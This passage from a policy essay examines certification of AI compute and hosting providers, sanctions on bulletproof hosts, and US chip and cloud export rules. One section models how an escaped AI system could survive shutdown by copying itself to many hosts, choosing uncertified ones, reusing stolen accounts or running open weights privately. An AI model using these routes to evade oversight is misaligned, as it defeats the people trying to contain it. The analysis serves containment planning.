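4. Someone who did not run the tests, and who earns nothing from the outcome, decides whether to revoke the certificate.
5. The certifier publishes the decision with its reasons and the date on which it takes effect.

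If someone has used a planted credential, the certifier should suspend the provider at once and investigate afterwards. A two-week appeal period is a compromise between Aethir's three days, which a small company could easily miss over a holiday, and io.net's reconsideration process, which takes a month.

Mozilla's handling of Entrust is a better model than MATCH. Mozilla published a list of the incidents, gave Entrust a deadline for its plan, let outsiders criticise the plan in public and explained its decision. This took several months, which was acceptable because the faulty certificates did little harm in the meantime.

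### How quickly buyers' software learns

Revocation protects a buyer only after the buyer's software detects it. Suppose a provider gets 10,000 requests an hour from agents that each check a directory once a day, at different times. They detect a revocation 12 hours late on average, so they send the provider about 120,000 requests in the meantime. With hourly checks, they send about 5,000.

Software can also apply a partial removal incorrectly. Many programs other than browsers use Mozilla's list of trusted authorities, but their copies usually leave out the date after which new certificates are invalid. Before the cut-off, Ayer found in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that most of these programs would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, while some would reject old ones that were supposed to work. Ayer also points out that an authority can get around such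 a date by backdating its certificates.

For AI marketplaces, certificates that expire after a day would avoid much of this trouble. The certifier's server would renew them automatically and revoke one by not renewing it. Agents would need to understand only the expiry date, and a provider could not extend it without forging the certifier's signature. But if the server failed for more than a day, every honest provider would lose its certificate too. The certifier would need a backup server, and agents would need instructions for an outage, such as to continue with low-risk requests but hold back any that contain passwords or private data.

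## Can certification limit providers that never apply for it?

A voluntary certificate binds only the providers that want one. It can still affect the others if they need chips, network connections, payment services, closed AI models or large contracts from companies that refuse to deal with uncertified providers. The US government has started to use access to chips in a similar way. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips that they know a data centre will use to supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. But small hosts can stay outside such rules, and an AI system that had escaped its developer's control might need only a small host.

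### Do customers who are turned away find another host?

If certified hosts become stricter, the customers they refuse may move to uncertified ones. If all of them did, certification would move forbidden work without reducing it. The closest evidence comes from bulletproof hosts, which Intel 471's *Zservers* (2025) describes as providers that cater to online criminals by refusing to respond to abuse complaints.

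Sanctions have often failed to close such hosts. The European Union sanctioned one, Stark Industries, on May 20, 2025. According to Krebs on Security's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025), the press had reported the planned sanctions about 12 days earlier, and the two brothers named in them moved much of the company's address space to a new firm in Moldova. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) found that the business reappeared under a Dutch company with little disruption. Dutch investigators raided the successor on May 22, 2026, according to NameOcean's *When a Rebrand Isn't Enough* (2026).

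Silent Push (2025) detected that Aeza Group, another bulletproof host, also moved its infrastructure after US sanctions in July 2025. Changing its name helps a host less when authorities seize its equipment. In February 2025 the Dutch authorities took offline 127 servers linked to a third host, Zservers, but a host with enough money can rent more.

These cases show that hosts can return, but not how many of their customers follow. There are better figures for booters, websites that sell attacks which flood a target with traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied what happened after police seized many booters' web addresses in December 2022 and May 2023. More than half of the sites in the first wave came back, after a median of one day, and all of those in the second came back, after a median of two days. But the sites that returned had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before.

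Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% after the first wave of seizures and hardly at all after the second, and the effect lasted about six weeks at most. Some of the missing visitors had probably moved to competitors. The seizures therefore hurt individual sellers much more than they hurt the market.

Unlike a seizure, certification would let an uncertified host keep its address, so customers could still find it easily. But certified hosts would refuse bad customers every day, not just in two waves, so the effect might last longer.

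The most encouraging evidence comes from *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian et al., 2019), which analysed databases that police seized from MaxiDed, a bulletproof host. MaxiDed ran a marketplace whose servers came from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies. Its profit margins were so thin that even a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable. A certificate that required legitimate hosts to identify their resellers could have raised MaxiDed's costs, but only if many hosts had enforced the requirement, because MaxiDed could easily replace a few suppliers.

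Expelling rule-breakers from certified hosts can be useful even if some of them move to uncertified ones. Suppose certified hosts have 9,000 customers, uncertified hosts have 1,000, and 1% of each group break the rules. The certified hosts expel 80 of their 90 rule-breakers. Half of those give up, and the other 40 move to uncertified hosts. The total number of rule-breakers falls from 100 to 60, and 50 of them are now at uncertified hosts, where they make up 4.8% of customers. Blocking traffic from those hosts would stop most of the remaining abuse, but would also cut off 990 honest customers.

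### What uncertified providers still need from others

To keep chips from uncertified data centres, sellers would have to know who will use each chip, even after a resale. The new US rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, has a similar requirement, though it uses licences instead of certificates. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them.

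The rule applies when a data centre supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The rule counts data centres that work as one system together, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between them.

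The rule also covers a data centre that starts serving such customers after it has received its chips. But the bureau has less power over a data centre that already has all the chips it needs, because its main threat is to restrict future exports. Others may hide who owns a customer, or get chips through a third country. To limit this, the rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion.

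Chip controls also change with policy. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for some chip exports to China and Macau and began reviewing applications case by case, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

Carriers could limit uncertified hosts by refusing to connect them, since a host needs at least one carrier to reach the rest of the internet. To do this, they would need a reliable list of which networks belong to which hosts, and the legal right to disconnect uncertified hosts. Hosts could avoid the refusal by connecting through another company or registering their network under a new name.

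A government can restrict network services by order. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Final Determination* (2026) bars RETN, a network carrier, from selling internet connections, data centre space and several related services to US customers from January 1, 2027. The bureau acted because it saw a security risk, not because RETN lacked a certificate. The order also binds RETN's successors, which makes the ban harder to avoid by renaming the company.

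Recorded Future argues that sanctions on hosts don't work unless RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, also intervenes. Stark operated for a year after the sanctions, which supports this view. But withdrawing a host's addresses would also disconnect its honest customers.

**Payment.** Card companies could require a certificate from every provider, as they already require compliance with PCI DSS, and check applicants against a shared list of expelled merchants. Providers can avoid this by accepting cryptocurrency, as Edgevana and Conway Cloud already do. The issuer of a digital dollar such as USDC can freeze the money in a particular wallet, but a provider can ask for a currency that nobody can freeze.

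A relay that sells Claude or GPT needs access to the developer's API. A developer could accept only certified relays, but it would also have to detect relays that buy access through ordinary customer accounts. The market in unofficial API access shows that developers often fail to stop this. Developers can't restrict who serves an open-weight model in this way, because anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it.

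Governments and big companies can require certification in their contracts, for subcontractors as well as for the provider. This gives providers that want their business a strong reason to apply, but it has no effect on a provider whose customers are criminals.

Restricting chips is probably the best of these ways to control large data centres, which need thousands of chips. A small relay may own none, so restricting its payments and its access to closed models matters more.

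### Proposals to make hosts check their customers

Governments could also skip voluntary certification and legally require every host to check its customers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose adapting banks' identity checks. A cloud company would verify customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would change over time to cover the most advanced AI projects without burdening ordinary developers.

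One argument for controlling rentals of computing power is that a provider can limit how much a customer gets and cut off access at any time. A government that has allowed the sale of a chip cannot easily take the chip back. Rental controls can therefore be narrower than a ban on selling chips to a whole country.

Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give hosts four roles: to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and act against those who break the rules. They argue that hosts can often tell whether a large job is training a model or running one, and how much computing it has used, without reading the customer's data. A host can estimate the amount from figures it needs for billing anyway:

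operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

For example, 1,000 H100s that each perform about 10^15 operations per second, at 40% of capacity for 30 days, perform about 10^24 operations.

These estimates could reveal a large training run, but not its purpose. A customer could also split the work among several hosts so that each sees only a job below the threshold. To detect this, the government would have to combine the hosts' reports, and it would need other countries to require similar reports. Both papers recognise the need for international cooperation.

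### What governments have done

The United States has tried several versions of these ideas.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Customer-identification rule for cloud companies, proposed January 2024 | Apparently never finalised |
| Validated end-user programme for data centres, created October 2024 | Probably still in force in its original form |
| AI Diffusion Rule, issued January 2025 | Withdrawn in May 2025 and formally rescinded in November 2026 |
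| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House in January 2026, but apparently not law |
| Cloud Security Act, introduced June 2026 | Apparently still a bill |
| Remote-access rule for chips | In force since November 19, 2026 |

The proposed identification rule came closest to Egan and Heim's plan. It would have required US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. This reporting requirement was based on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

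The validated end-user programme is closer to certification. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended this older export scheme to data centres. A data centre had to apply, but it had a good reason to do so, because approved sites could receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

The programme's conditions cover most steps of a certification scheme. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), an approved data centre may have to admit US inspectors and limit the computing power it supplies to customers of concern. It must also certify how it will use the chips, and may transfer them within the country only to another of its own approved sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it could also require regular reports, strong security, and assurances from the local government. The export regulations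 list approved sites by name and location, so the scope of the approval is clear.

Three months later the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, added security requirements to the data centre programme that would have applied from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The government never enforced the rule. Since the programme came first, rescinding the rule should restore the programme's original terms.

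In July 2026 the government also let G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and its affiliate Core42 receive advanced chips without individual licences. According to CustomsMobile, which reproduces US regulations, they may receive the chips at any of their addresses in the country, and the approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless the bureau acts first. The expiry date is useful, but the approval is broader than those under the data centre programme, which cover specific sites.

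None of these measures dealt fully with renting. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the bureau decided in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore legally rent one in another country. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control remote access directly.

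The Cloud Security Act takes a milder approach by letting cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Its sponsors said in June that customers could still rent chips they were not allowed to buy, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

The November rule narrows this gap by controlling the chips that overseas data centres use to serve such customers. Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to these companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shoppers see.

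The rule still leaves a large gap. A data centre inside the United States does not need an export licence to buy chips, so renting from one appears to fall outside the rule. The new rule does not make the Remote Access Security Act redundant, because the Act could cover these rentals.

### AI systems running without oversight

An AI system that escaped its developer's control would need somewhere to run. Certified hosts could make it harder for the system to run on their machines by checking who opens an account, keeping records of payments and machines, and shutting machines down quickly when someone reports a problem. The records could also help investigators find other copies of the system. If it had paid for one server with a wallet, a host could search for other servers paid for with the same wallet.

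The host would need staff who can act at any hour. They should suspend the machine and preserve its data rather than delete it, so that investigators can learn where else the system has gone. A certifier could test this with unannounced drills. Some certified providers failed to reply to FedRAMP's email test, which suggests that such drills would find problems.

Most of the thresholds in the US proposals would not cover such a system. The executive order behind the AI part of the cloud rule provisionally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. At the speed in the earlier example, 1,000 H100s would take about eight years to perform that many operations. Running a trained model takes far less computation, and many capable open models fit on one or two servers with eight GPUs each. The November rule's threshold equals about 95 such servers with H100s, and it applies only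 to customers with ties to particular countries.

Certification would probably be better at detecting an escaped system than at stopping it. Suppose the system has copied itself to ten hosts chosen at random, and 90% of all hosts are certified and will shut it down when asked. The probability that all ten hosts are certified is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

So there is a 65% chance that at least one copy survives, and it could then make more. By contrast, investigators need only one host to notice. If each certified host has a 20% chance of noticing the copy on its machines, the probability that at least one of them does is

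1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.2)^10 ≈ 86%

These figures assume that the hosts notice independently, and that the system does not deliberately choose hosts that ask no questions. If it chose only those hosts, certified hosts would never see it.

Certification does not cover a system running on a privately owned computer because there is no host to notify, although a network carrier could disconnect it. A system using a stolen account can rely on an identity check that the real customer passed months ago. Hosts could look for sudden changes in use, but they would also flag honest customers who start a new project.

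Whether a developer can stop an escaped system also depends on which model the system uses. If the system is an agent that sends requests to a closed model, the model's developer can stop it by closing its account, at least until it finds another account. No developer can switch off a system that runs an open-weight model on its own machine.

Human attackers already use these uncertified sources. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI agents. The agency explained that attackers combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is good evidence that people who want to break the rules can get AI without an approved provider.

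The report concerns tools that people control, not escaped AI systems, and Martin's account of it does not give the share of attacks that used each source. Those shares matter because stricter certification checks on relays might reduce the use of resold access but would do little about open models on private machines. The agency also found that these attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, so for now defenders can often catch them even when nobody has checked the host. It warned that future tools might be stealthier.

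### Privacy, small hosts and market power

Identity checks would require hosts to collect passports, company records and payment details from many customers who have done nothing wrong, and a careless host could leak this information. Journalists and dissidents also have good reasons to rent a server without giving their names. A separate company could instead verify customers and send the host only a confirmation. The host would then have less to leak, and investigators could still get a customer's name from the verifying company with a court order.

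Screening would also produce many false accusations, because few customers are dangerous. Suppose one customer in 10,000 belongs to a forbidden group, and a screening system flags 90% of those customers and 1% of the others. Among a million customers, it would flag 90 of the 100 forbidden ones and about 10,000 others, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. Hosts should therefore investigate a flag before they close an account, and laws that encourage them to report suspicions should also penalise careless reports.

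Compliance costs fall most heavily on small hosts. If checking customers and paying auditors costs $100,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a host that earns $1 million, but only 0.001% for one that earns $10 billion. Small hosts may have to close, sell to a large competitor or operate without a certificate. If they operate without one, strict certification would increase the number of uncertified hosts.

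Some of the US rules also favour large American companies directly. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries does not apply to companies with a US headquarters or parent, provided the exporter reports the sales. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a licence to buy chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. Similarly, Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among the companies that could benefit from the relaxed rules in the United Arab Emirates.

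The exception may have a good security reason, since the US government can investigate and punish an American company more easily. But the location of a company's headquarters is a poor substitute for evidence about its conduct. A fairer rule would give a local company the same access once it passed an independent inspection, which is roughly what the data centre programme offered.

Exempting small hosts would protect competition, but it would also leave unchecked the hosts that an escaped AI system is most likely to use. A better compromise would be to ask every host for a few cheap safeguards, such as a verified owner, basic customer records and a contact who can shut a machine down at any hour, and to require full audits only of large hosts. A marketplace could spread the cost by checking customers and staffing the emergency contact for all its small hosts.
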